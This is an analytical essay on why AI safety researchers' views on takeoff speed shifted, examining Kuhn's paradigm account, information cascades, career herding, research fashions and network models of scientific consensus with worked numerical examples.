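Kuhn's account suggests five things to look for:

- Researchers notice anomalies, and worry about them, before opinion moves.
- New model problems replace the old ones.
- The vocabulary changes, and old words take on new meanings.
- People drop some old questions without having answered them.
- Those who are young or new to the field move first.

Some of these are weak signs of a paradigm change, because an ordinary response to evidence would produce them too. People who change their minds for good reasons have usually noticed a problem first, and they may well invent clearer terms. The dropped questions are a stronger sign, because a field that was only weighing evidence would have little reason to abandon a question it still couldn't answer. Kuhn also proposed looking for a shift in which works researchers cite, which anyone with a citation database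 can check.

Researchers have tested the claim about newcomers the most. Kuhn quotes the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. Historians and economists call this Planck's principle.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim in 1978 on British scientists' response to Darwin. According to Hektoen International, they followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on whether they accepted evolution. Other summaries call age a minor factor. Age was not decisive in either account, but a sample of 78 cannot rule out a modest effect. If the sample were split into a younger and an older half, a gap in acceptance of less than about 20 percentage points would be hard to tell from chance. A study of geologists contradicted Planck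 more directly, finding that the older ones accepted plate tectonics sooner than the younger ones.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, took Planck's remark about death more literally. From nearly 13,000 elite life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They took the papers that each of these stars had led in the last five years of life, used an algorithm to find other papers with similar content, and treated each resulting cluster as a small subfield. This gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 comparable ones whose star had lived. They measured how much publishing changed after the death in the first group and subtracted the change over the same years in the second.

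Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. After five years the rise had made up for the fall. The growth was strongest among the papers that later became most cited, with an increase of about 38% in the top 1%. It came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, though they were not necessarily beginners. They also drew on work from outside the subfield. Papers that cited nothing from the subfield increased by about 14%, while papers that did cite it showed no growth.

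This fits what Kuhn wrote better than Planck's version. Kuhn said that innovators are usually young *or* new to the field, so studies of age alone miss half of his claim. The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on federal grant review panels and only three had been journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge a famous name. Entry rose by about 13% after the death of a more highly cited star and by only 4% after that of a less cited one, which supports their explanation.

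However, Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and did not ask anyone what they believed. The newcomers' work mostly did not overturn the subfield's earlier views, and the paper warns against applying its results to fields organised differently from the life sciences. The study shows that a prominent person can affect who works on a question, but not that the people who stay refuse to change their minds. In AI safety, Bostrom and Yudkowsky largely stopped defending their takeoff scenarios for some years, which might have had a similar effect on a smaller scale. But Hanson and Christiano had both challenged Yudkowsky openly without waiting for anyone to leave.

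### Good reasons can work through newcomers

Cohort replacement alone doesn't show that a change of view was fashion, because good arguments can also leave the older members on their original side. Suppose an experienced researcher starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a fast takeoff, and a newcomer starts at 1 to 1. Both then read arguments that favour a slow takeoff by 4 to 1. The experienced researcher ends at 9 to 4 in favour of a fast takeoff, and the newcomer at 4 to 1 in favour of a slow one. Both responded to the same evidence in the same way, but a survey would find that only the newcomer had joined the slow-takeoff side.

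In a passage Kuhn quotes, Darwin similarly did not expect to convince experienced naturalists who had always seen the facts from the opposite point of view. He looked instead to young naturalists, who could judge both sides impartially. Kuhn does not regard lifelong resistance as a breach of scientific standards, because confidence that the old paradigm will eventually solve its problems makes people explore it thoroughly.

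Newcomers can just as easily absorb a view from whoever teaches or hires them, so their opinions carry more weight if they read both sides before taking a position. Many newcomers to AI safety probably did not, because Christiano made his case in a clear public post and the reply took three and a half years to appear.

### From seed AI to the trained network

The best case for a paradigm change in AI safety lies in its exemplars. The older exemplar was the "seed AI", Yudkowsky's 1998 term for a program that understands its own code well enough to improve it, and is then better at making the next improvement. The idea raises research problems, such as how an agent can be sure that its rewritten self will keep the same goals, and MIRI tried to solve these mathematically.

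The newer exemplar is a neural network that acquires its abilities through training. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short video clips looked more like a backflip, so nobody had to define one. This example raises different problems, such as what a network learns when people can no longer judge its behaviour reliably, and how to find out what is going on inside it.

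A sudden takeoff seems natural to people who picture AI as a self-rewriting program, since one missing idea could hold the program back until somebody supplies it. Picturing AI as a trained network makes a gradual takeoff seem more natural, because there is usually a smaller network that is nearly as good. To people who think of AI as a trained network, Christiano's claim that a slightly worse system will come first can seem almost too obvious to argue for, which is how Kuhn says paradigms work.

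However, Yudkowsky changed his exemplar too. In a 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, which *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes, he wrote that he would now talk about "capability gain", meaning how an AI's power grows with more resources and further optimisation. He called self-improvement only one input to this, and pointed to the rapid recent progress in Go, which had involved nothing like a seed AI. He still expected a fast takeoff, so the new exemplar may have made slow takeoff easier to believe, but it did not settle the matter. Kuhn describes a similar case in which nineteenth-century chemists could all use the tools that came out of John Dalton's atomic theory and still disagree, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed.

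The other predictions have a mixed record. There was hardly a crisis, since machine learning already dominated AI when *Superintelligence* came out, and people who expected a jump did not see this as a problem for their view. In his postscript, Kuhn allowed that revolutions can happen without a crisis, and that new tools from one specialty can cause a crisis in another. Deep learning, which came mostly from outside AI safety, would be a natural candidate for such a tool. But allowing revolutions without a crisis makes Kuhn's account fit this case only by giving up its prediction that a crisis comes first.

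The vocabulary did change. Besides moving away from "seed AI", people began to describe takeoff as continuous or discontinuous instead of slow or fast. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, they made the second change because "slow" was a misleading name for a view about what happens before a fast takeoff is supposed to begin. This looks more like people clarifying an argument than like people living in different worlds, in Kuhn's sense.

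One lost question is how a self-rewriting agent keeps its goals. Few researchers outside MIRI still work on it, and nobody has solved it. In 2014, Christiano gave a reason to set it aside when he argued that it would turn out to be a special case of reasoning under uncertainty. Researchers never stopped asking the larger question of what happens when AI begins to improve AI. The philosopher Will MacAskill suggested that the newer arguments for AI risk had little in common with the older ones except their conclusion. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* disputes this. It reads the older argument as showing that growth will be very rapid once AI reaches human level, and the newer ones as concerning progress up to that point. In an interview, Christiano similarly described rough agreement in the field that progress would have exploded by then.

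This counts against a deep incommensurability. Kuhn thought that people on opposite sides of a revolution could not find out precisely where they disagreed, but here the two sides seem to have come fairly close. Christiano and Yudkowsky did struggle in 2021, though, to find an event on which their predictions differed.

### A field without a paradigm

People who work on AI alignment often call their field pre-paradigmatic. They disagree about what the central problem is and have no result that everyone tries to imitate. If they are right, the field had no paradigm to change. Kuhn first defined a paradigm as something the whole field recognises, and AI safety had nothing of the kind in 2014 or 2021.

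Kuhn later weakened this requirement. By 1969 he held that the competing schools of an immature science also have paradigms, though not the sort that reliably produces solvable puzzles, and that a revolution can take place in a group of fewer than 25 people. MIRI and the researchers around Christiano could each count as such a school. In that case, there were two schools with different exemplars, one of which grew much faster, rather than a single community that went through a crisis and converted.

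That description is probably more accurate, but it explains less. If a revolution doesn't require a crisis and can happen within a very small group, almost any change of opinion in a research field can count as one, and an account that fits nearly everything has likelihood ratios close to 1. A narrower, falsifiable claim remains: people who learned about AI from trained networks were more likely to expect a slow takeoff than people who learned about it from the idea of a seed AI, even when both groups had read the same arguments about takeoff.

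### Telling conversion from replacement

Finding out whether people converted or newcomers replaced them requires panel data, which come from asking the same individuals the same question over several years. Averages across the field can't distinguish the two. Suppose a field has 100 members in 2016, of whom 30% expect a slow takeoff. By 2021, half of them have left, 150 people have joined, and 70% of the 200 members expect a slow takeoff. The 50 who stayed could have moved only from 30% to 40%, with 80% of the newcomers favouring slow takeoff, or both groups could now stand at 70%.

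If the people who left had the same views as those who stayed, the change in the average splits into two parts:

(share who stayed × change in their view) + (share who are new × gap between their view and the old average)

In the first history this gives 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 50, or 2.5 points from conversion and 37.5 from newcomers. In the second it gives 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 40, or 10 and 30. Newcomers account for most of the change even in the second history, where many old members converted. This will be true of any field that grows so quickly, so we can conclude little from the fact that newcomers moved the average. The useful figure is how far the people who stayed moved, which is 10 points in the first history and 40 in the second.

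A good panel survey would have asked for probabilities under a fixed definition of takeoff, before and after Christiano's post of February 2018. It would have kept questioning people who left the field, since they may have left because they disagreed, and it would have questioned newcomers before they joined and again a year or two later. Newcomers who already expected a slow takeoff would suggest selection, either by themselves or by whoever funded and hired them. Those who came to expect it after joining would have learned it in the field, from its arguments or from its members. Nobody can now run this survey for 2016. Dated forum posts, emails and private documents are the nearest substitute, but they overrepresent people who wrote a lot, and those people may have been unusually reluctant to abandon a position they had defended in writing.

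## Cascades, herding and fashion: consensus as imitation

People who join a field and soon share its opinions may have just copied them. Copying is often sensible, because other people know things we don't, but it can lead a whole group of sensible people to the wrong answer. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts by thinking there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable.

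Suppose 99 of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first. She goes to A. The second person infers her tip, which cancels his own, so he falls back on the 51% and also goes to A. He would have gone there whatever his tip was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position he was. All 100 people end up at A, although between them they had overwhelming evidence for B. If the second person had followed his own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after that.

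### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently described the same process that year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In an information cascade, each person rationally copies earlier choices and ignores private evidence, so later choices add no information.

Their simplest model is easy to apply to takeoff. Suppose slow and fast takeoff are equally likely, and each researcher has a private signal, such as an impression from reading the arguments, that is right with probability *p*. The researchers announce their verdicts in turn. Each hears the earlier verdicts but not the signals behind them, wants only to be right, and tosses a coin if the evidence is balanced. Let *p* be 0.6, and suppose takeoff will be slow.

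- Ada goes first and has only her own signal, so she follows it. Everyone can infer what it was.
- Bruno agrees with Ada if his signal matches her verdict. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.
- Clara hears Ada and Bruno both say "slow". She knows that Ada's signal said slow and that Bruno's probably did. Even if her own says fast, the balance still favours slow, so she says "slow" too.

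Clara would have said "slow" whatever her own signal was, so the next person learns nothing from her verdict. Everyone after her is in the same position and also says "slow". If Ada and Bruno had disagreed, their signals would have cancelled out, and Clara would have relied on her own, as Ada did.

Ada and Bruno both give the correct verdict with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.48, where the 0.2 is the chance that Bruno has a wrong signal and the coin saves him. They both give the wrong verdict with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.28, and they disagree with probability 0.24. For any *p*, these three probabilities are p(p+1)/2, (1−p)(2−p)/2 and p(1−p). A disagreement only starts the process again with the same odds, so the long-run chance of a correct cascade is the first probability divided by the sum of the first two:

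p(p+1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

At *p* = 0.6 this is 0.48/0.76, or about 63%, so hearing others' verdicts improves people's accuracy by only three percentage points. If 75 people with the same quality of signal had voted without hearing one another, the majority would have been right about 96% of the time. A larger group would not make the cascade more accurate, because the chance that one hasn't started after ten people is less than 0.1%.

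Better signals help, but less than one might hope. With *p* at 0.75, the cascade is right about 81% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of the field, compares this with a group whose members see each other's signals and so eventually settle on the truth. That group improves on what each person would achieve using only their own signal. People who see only verdicts always get less than half of that improvement, and at *p* = 0.6 they get about 8% of it.

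A well-informed leader can make a group less accurate. Suppose Ada's signal is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%. Bruno now defers to her even when their signals differ, and everyone after him does the same, which makes the whole group right 61% of the time instead of 63%. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which avoids this problem. In AI safety, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the first to write about takeoff at length, and most later researchers formed their views after reading them.

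Bruno also has little reason to form his own opinion if doing so takes any effort. If his signal is as good as Ada's, it either matches her view and changes nothing, or conflicts with it and leaves him to choose at random. Either way, he is no more likely to be right than if he had copied her, so he does best to copy her, and so does everyone after him. This version of the model may be the most realistic for takeoff, where forming an independent view can take weeks of reading.

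### A large consensus that breaks easily

A cascade rests on the evidence of the few people who started it, however many join later. After Ada and Bruno have both said "slow", the odds on slow takeoff are about 1.7 to 1, and they are still 1.7 to 1 after a thousand people have agreed. Now suppose somebody publishes a report that favours fast takeoff by 1.4 to 1, slightly weaker evidence than a single private signal of 1.5 to 1. The odds on slow takeoff fall to about 1.2 to 1. Anyone whose own signal points to fast takeoff now has more reason to trust it than to follow the crowd, so the cascade breaks and people's verdicts become informative again.

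Because cascades are so fragile, a little public evidence can make them much more likely to be right. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of a small chance of public news before each person chooses, with *p* at 0.75. An average of one release per thousand people raises the chance that the cascade is right from 81% to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

A consensus built on a lot of independent evidence should survive a modest argument against it, but one produced by a cascade may not, however many people share it. By this test, the older consensus in AI safety looks more like a cascade than the newer one. If most people who expected a sudden takeoff had taken the idea from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, one clear post could have been enough to make them consult their own judgment. That would explain why "Takeoff speeds" had so much influence even though, as Garfinkel noted,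 somebody could have written it a decade earlier.

But breaking a cascade doesn't guarantee that the next consensus will be better founded. In a numerical example from the 1992 paper, people have settled into a cascade when they learn that the right answer may have changed. There is a 5% chance that it really has. The doubt alone is enough to break the cascade, and a new one forms on whatever the next few people happen to think. The group ends up reversing its behaviour more than 9% of the time, so opinion changes nearly twice as often as the facts do. (AI safety's opinion turned again after 2023, which fits this pattern, but it also fits a field that received new evidence.)

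Cascades also depend on who happened to speak first, so separate groups should often settle on different answers. Tonsillectomy may be an example. Doctors removed the tonsils of millions of children without controlled studies to support the practice. In 1938 some English regions performed the operation at half the national rate and others at three times that rate, and the only explanation anyone could find was local medical opinion. In a slightly similar case in AI safety, Shah and Daniel remembered 2016 differently, which Shah thought might come from their living on different continents. Two people's memories are weak evidence, though, and people may also have moved to where others already agreed with them.

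### Careers, repetition and the wish to agree

Everyone in a cascade is trying to be right, but people may also agree because disagreeing is bad for them. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled this in a 1990 paper on investment. In their model, able managers tend to see the same genuine information, while poor managers see only noise. An employer who can't observe ability will therefore take agreement with other managers as a sign of it. A manager who doubts a colleague's decision may still copy it, because being wrong together damages a reputation less than being wrong alone. As Banerjee points out, this kind of herding depends on people being rewarded for convincing someone else that they are right, and it can occur with only two people.

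Conditions in AI safety seem to favor reputational herding. Nobody can check a takeoff forecast for years, so a grantmaker or senior colleague may have little to judge a young researcher by except whether the researcher's views sound sensible. However, the field also rewards original disagreement. Christiano publicly contradicted its founders and became one of its most respected researchers. I expect reputational pressure was strongest among people without an established name, who also leave the fewest written records.

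People who conform for the sake of their careers may privately disagree with what they say, whereas people in a cascade believe it, even though they have set their own evidence aside. Career conformists should therefore answer differently in an anonymous survey than they do in public. Their agreement should also be harder to break than a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that conformity based on sanctions gets more robust as more people join, since there are more people to offend.

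Some people dislike disagreeing with their peers. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2023) introduces the subject with the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, who made his students wash their hands and saw the death rate in his clinic plummet. He published his findings, but other doctors took offence at the suggestion that their hands were unclean and rejected the practice. They also had a theoretical objection, though a bad one, that his theory of "cadaverous particles" was too far from their own theories of disease. Semmelweis's evidence was strong and public, so a simple information cascade doesn't explain their resistance well.

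In a 1999 article on risk regulation, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described another mechanism, the availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. Some also join in because they don't want to seem indifferent to the danger. One of the article's cases is the American panic of 1989 over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. After a television programme linked it to cancer in children, alarm spread much faster than evidence about the size of the risk.

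If availability cascades had decided the matter, I would have expected fast takeoff to win. A machine that becomes superintelligent over a weekend is a vivid story that people had been retelling for years, while a decade of increasingly disruptive AI is harder to picture. So cascades explain the popularity of fast takeoff better than its decline. They could still have helped the newer view later, once its own short summaries were circulating. In that case, people's confidence in it should have grown the more often they heard it, even without new arguments.

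### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first well-known test of cascade theory in 1997. They used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark, the other with two dark and one light. The experimenters chose an urn at random, and each participant in turn privately drew a ball, put it back, and announced a guess about which urn it was. The ball's colour was a private signal that was right two-thirds of the time, and a correct guess earned $2. In the basic version, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

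This shows that cascades occur among real people, but not that participants reasoned as the theory assumes. In that version of the experiment, someone who counted the guesses and followed the majority would usually have made the same choice as someone applying Bayes' rule.

One later analysis suggests that people copy too little. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 experiments and found that in most cases where participants would have done better to follow others, they followed their own signal instead. On average, they abandoned their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were higher than 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough.

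Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, think Weizsäcker overstated the problem. He had worked out the best choice partly from how often signals happened to be right in the data, whereas the participants knew the true accuracy. Using the true accuracy and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, they found that participants followed others 60% of the time when that paid better, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. Participants followed their own signal 92% of the time when that paid better, and needed odds of about 1.6 to 1 before they abandoned it. Their mistakes were not very expensive either, since in situations where copying was best they still earned 87% of what they could have. But when the same researchers collected almost 20,000 decisions in a single experiment, they found hardly any overall bias towards people's own signals,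 and participants lost much more money by copying others naively than by trusting their own signal too much. Participants seemed to treat each earlier choice as if it revealed a good deal of that person's private evidence, which it doesn't if that person was copying too.

So people sometimes copy too little and sometimes too much, and these experiments don't settle which mistake matters more outside the laboratory. A little stubbornness helps the group, though. If everyone in Bruno's position followed their own signal instead of tossing a coin, the chance of a correct cascade in the earlier example would rise from 63% to 69%, because two matching verdicts would then always reflect two matching signals. Rich and Liu (2024) argue in *The Independence Thesis in Practice* that cascades are better understood as a matter of epistemic cooperation than as irrational individuals making a rational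 group. On that view, someone who reports an independent judgment may be contributing to what the group knows rather than making a mistake.

But incentives matter a great deal. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, ran a version of the experiment that gave participants a reason to match their reports to other people's, and observed substantial cascades. If AI safety rewards agreement, this version is a better guide to the field than one that pays people only for being right.

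Unlike people following the takeoff debate, laboratory participants also know exactly how reliable their signal is. Someone who has just read Christiano and Yudkowsky has no idea whether their impression is right 60% or 51% of the time, and may reasonably suspect that the experts have already considered anything a newcomer would think of. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1955 experiment in which people were more easily influenced by others when they were less certain of their own judgment. Newcomers to AI safety therefore probably deferred more than Weizsäcker's figures would suggest, and Garfinkel's and Daniel's recollections fit this.

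### Fashions in research

Economists model the choice of a belief much like the choice of a restaurant, while sociologists of science have paid more attention to what researchers do with a belief once they have it. In the title of a 1969 article, Diana Crane asked whether fashion in science exists. This is hard to answer because fashionable topics and promising ones attract people in much the same way. Her book *Invisible Colleges* (1972) describes how research specialties grow slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off, as an epidemic does. Researchers copying each other would produce this curve, but so would a good result spreading by word of mouth. We can therefore learn very little about why slow takeoff gained support from how quickly it did.

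The sociologist Herbert Blumer, also writing in 1969, listed conditions under which fashion can take hold in any area of life, including science. There must be rival proposals, no open test that can settle which is best, and prestigious figures who back one or another. The takeoff debate met all of these conditions, but they only make fashion possible. People in a field that meets them can still think carefully.

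It can be reasonable to follow fashion in choosing what to study, because the value of working on a topic depends partly on how many others work on it and supply tools, criticism and jobs. This reason doesn't apply to beliefs about takeoff speed, since whether takeoff will be slow doesn't depend on how many people expect it to be.

Joan Fujimura's 1988 study of cancer research shows how evidence and fashion can become mixed up. During the 1980s, many laboratories took up the theory that cancer starts when certain normal genes change into cancer-causing ones, called oncogenes. The theory came with techniques for cutting, copying and reading DNA, which had become standard enough for biologists from other specialties to learn. Fujimura argues that this package of theory and methods created a bandwagon because it gave laboratories problems they could solve with skills and equipment they had or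 could get. Each laboratory that adopted it made it more attractive to the next by adding trained students, shared materials and interest from funders. Nobody had to be fooled, and oncogenes did turn out to be an important part of cancer, but a laboratory could join without first weighing the theory carefully against its rivals.

Safety research based on machine learning looks like a package of this kind. Its theory is that advanced AI will resemble today's trained networks, and its methods are experiments on such networks using widely available software. A student can get a result in months, which is much harder with a mathematical theory of self-rewriting agents. Someone who adopts the package for its methods may also absorb its theory, including the expectation that AI will improve gradually.

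This explanation doesn't fit the timing well. According to Daniel, the older view had already lost its hold by the summer of 2017, when there were still few such experiments to imitate. The package probably explains the spread of slow takeoff among later recruits better than it explains how the shift began. One could test this by checking whether researchers changed their view of takeoff before or after they changed their methods. Evidence that they mostly changed their methods first would favour Fujimura's mechanism over persuasion.

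### When people publish their reasons

The online debate about takeoff has some features of a cascade. People wrote in sequence, under names that readers recognised, and later writers knew what earlier ones had concluded. The forum LessWrong, where a lot of the debate took place, lets readers vote on posts and displays the scores. In March 2009, Johnicholas (2009) raised the possibility in *Information cascades* that votes on the site could cascade, and the same week another user offered a tool that hid authors' names and vote counts. The rumour that "people at OpenAI had short timelines" fits the model almost perfectly, because those who heard it learned what supposedly well-informed people had concluded but none of their reasons.

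Most of the important contributions, unlike that rumour, gave reasons that readers could check for themselves. Christiano, for example, published an argument thousands of words long. In the model, this is close to letting everyone see each other's signals, and a group that sees enough independent signals eventually gets the right answer. Readers can also rebut a bad argument when its reasoning is published, which they can't do with a bare verdict. If everyone had read the arguments carefully and added their own criticisms, a pure information cascade could not have lasted long.

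Opinions about takeoff also come in degrees. The cascade model needs people to choose between a few options, so that a weak private signal has no visible effect. Someone who moves from 70% to 65% after reading a good objection, and says so, still passes on a little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that cascades generally don't occur when people can adjust their choices this finely. Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff is the kind of statement that keeps a cascade from forming. The model also has Ada, Bruno and Clara speak only once each, while researchers can argue repeatedly and change their minds.

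These protections are weaker in practice. Few readers have time to study every argument, and in conversation a carefully hedged estimate easily becomes "Paul expects a slow takeoff", which others can then copy. Partial communication doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each person learns all the earlier verdicts and the private signal of the person just before them, and follows their own signal when the evidence is balanced. If the first four people agree, everybody after them will still copy them, whether or not they are right. In science generally, Bikhchandani and colleagues expect a theory's success to depend partly on the reputation of its early supporters, because few people have examined the evidence that the earth is round, and even physicists can't check every major theory.

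Publishing reasons makes blind copying less likely, but it also gives everyone the same evidence, so their agreement supports a view less strongly than agreement based on independent evidence would. The model leaves out this effect because its private signals are independent.

A field would need only a few careful readers to do better than a cascade. Suppose that in a field of 75 people, only 11 judge the arguments for themselves, each with a 60% chance of being right, and the other 64 adopt the majority view of those 11. If the 11 make independent errors, the field will be right about 75% of the time, compared with 63% in a cascade and 96% if all 75 had judged independently. An outsider who heard only everyone's final views couldn't tell this field from a cascade.

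## Epistemic communities: consensus as the product of a network

In a cascade, people give their verdicts one at a time, and each person hears all the earlier ones. But researchers hear mostly from the people they work with, live near or follow online. Two groups with the same evidence might reach different conclusions because their members talk to different people.

### Shared beliefs and shared ways of working

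The political scientist Peter Haas wanted to explain how governments come to cooperate on problems that their officials barely understand. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special journal issue, argued that officials who face uncertainty turn to specialists, and that the specialists' account of the problem then shapes what the officials think their country's interests are. He called a network of such specialists an epistemic community. Its members may come from several professions, but they have recognised expertise and share four things:

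- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem and what would solve it
- standards for judging claims in their field
- a policy aim

Haas had earlier studied the marine scientists and ecologists who helped persuade Mediterranean governments to control pollution from the land as well as oil from ships. He thought such experts differ from a lobby because they would withdraw from the policy debate if their causal beliefs turned out to be wrong. This willingness to withdraw is close to what defines an evidence-driven consensus, but it is hard to check in a community whose beliefs have never visibly failed.

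AI safety fitted this description poorly between 2016 and 2021. Its members shared the aim of preventing a catastrophe, but the two sides of the takeoff dispute disagreed about causes and had different standards of evidence. The field also lacked recognition. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics considered it "very fringe".

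Haas's idea is also better at explaining how experts influence governments than how they came to agree. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research looked only at groups of scientists, usually one case at a time. Someone who studies a single community that reached agreement can't easily tell which of its features produced the agreement.

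The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina used a similar-sounding term, epistemic culture, for the practices a field uses to produce knowledge. In a 1999 book she compared particle physicists with molecular biologists. The physicists work in huge collaborations and spend much of their time studying errors in their detectors. The biologists work in small laboratories, and when a procedure fails they often just vary it until something works. Members of an epistemic culture share such routines but can disagree about almost any particular claim, so people in AI safety could share an epistemic culture and still be divided over takeoff.

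### Forums, forecasts and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues applied this idea to AI safety in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024). Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into a community she had long noticed at the edges of academic events. The researchers started with the grants made by his FTX Future Fund, then analysed four sites where, in their view, the community produces and spreads its ideas. According to CITP, the Princeton research centre where they worked, these were online community-building (through forums and career advice), forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

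They argue that these practices reinforce one another and have merged several overlapping groups into one epistemic community. Their opening example is an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, follows the forums, and takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risk. She reads safety research on the same forums in her spare time. People like her bring the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

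Belief is only one reason people join. Ahmed told Hendrix that she kept meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Some computer science professors took money from the FTX fund to free themselves from a term's teaching, without asking what the donor hoped to achieve.

This shows how views could have spread by imitation. A student who gets her reading list, her job and her friends from the same people may rarely hear the other side from anyone she trusts. However, good arguments would spread through the same channels, and physics students also read a standard set of books and find jobs through their teachers. A comparison with another field would help show whether the views spread through imitation or good arguments, but Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately studied only this one. They also began after the shift was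 over and did not try to explain it.

The article has an insularity problem of its own. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited its special issue, told Hendrix the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Her co-editor said reviewers elsewhere had earlier found some papers too negative about the communities they described, and the editors wanted a more supportive process.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed, according to the keywords in the author's papers, and linked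 people who had written together. (This makes it a network of co-authors, not of citations.)

The researchers found that 83.1% of the links joined authors of the same kind. In 16.9% of the pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, the two could reach each other in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

The method produces some of this separation, because the same papers determine both an author's label and the author's links. Two people who write two safety papers together, and nothing else, will both count as safety authors and will be linked. Shuffling the labels removes the dependence between labels and links, so the comparison with chance probably exaggerates the gap.

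Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure is still 52.9% when the field labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration arises because a few people in any such network have far more co-authors than everyone else.

These data begin when the shift was nearly over and leave out the forum posts and private documents in which people argued about takeoff. They suggest that AI safety researchers seldom wrote papers with one group of likely critics, but they can't show how closely the people who debated takeoff were connected to one another.

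A closed group could still catch its mistakes if its members regularly tried to break each other's claims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, thinks alignment research does too little of this and proposes a code of eight principles that would, for example, require at least one independent and hostile replication of any major safety claim. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie was the only rater, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could still be as high as 28%.

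Nobody can replicate an essay about takeoff, but another of Navaie's principles would still apply. Hostile review would be the default, with the critique published alongside the original and rewards for people who find flaws. Somebody would then have had to write a full reply to "Takeoff speeds" in 2018, and readers could have compared the two arguments before choosing a side.

### How a well-connected group gives up too soon

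*The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman 2007) describes an exception to the common-sense view, as Angere and Olsson put it, that a group becomes more competent the more its members can communicate. Zollman found the exception using a model he took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

Imagine a group of doctors with an old treatment that cures half of all patients and a new one that may be better or worse. Each doctor estimates how likely the new treatment is to be better and uses whichever looks better. The doctors tell their neighbours in the network how their patients did, and everyone updates their estimates by Bayes' rule. Results from the old treatment don't change these estimates, because everyone already knows how well it works.

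If the new treatment is worse, the doctors who use it keep seeing bad results until they drop it. But if it is better and everyone drops it because of an unlucky run of patients, nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake.

Zollman's simulations compared networks such as a ring, in which each person hears from two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone. People in the complete network agreed sooner but settled on the worse option more often. He found this trade-off between speed and reliability to be robust.

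A small case with invented numbers shows where the trade-off comes from. Suppose the new treatment cures 60% of patients if it is better and 40% if it is worse. Each cure then multiplies the odds that it is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Dana and Emil both start with odds of 2 to 1 in its favour, and it really is better. A doctor gives up once failures outnumber cures by two, since the odds are then 2/1.5², or about 0.9 to 1. The chance that this ever happens is

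(0.4/0.6)² = 4/9, or about 44%

If Dana and Emil share every result, they keep one joint tally, so they have a 44% chance of giving up together. If they instead work apart and compare notes only when one of them is almost certain that the new treatment is better, the treatment is abandoned only if both give up separately. The probability of that is 4/9 × 4/9, or about 20%. Ten doctors who treat patients in turn and share each result at once still have a 44% chance of giving up. If they work apart, the chance that all ten give up is about 0.03%.

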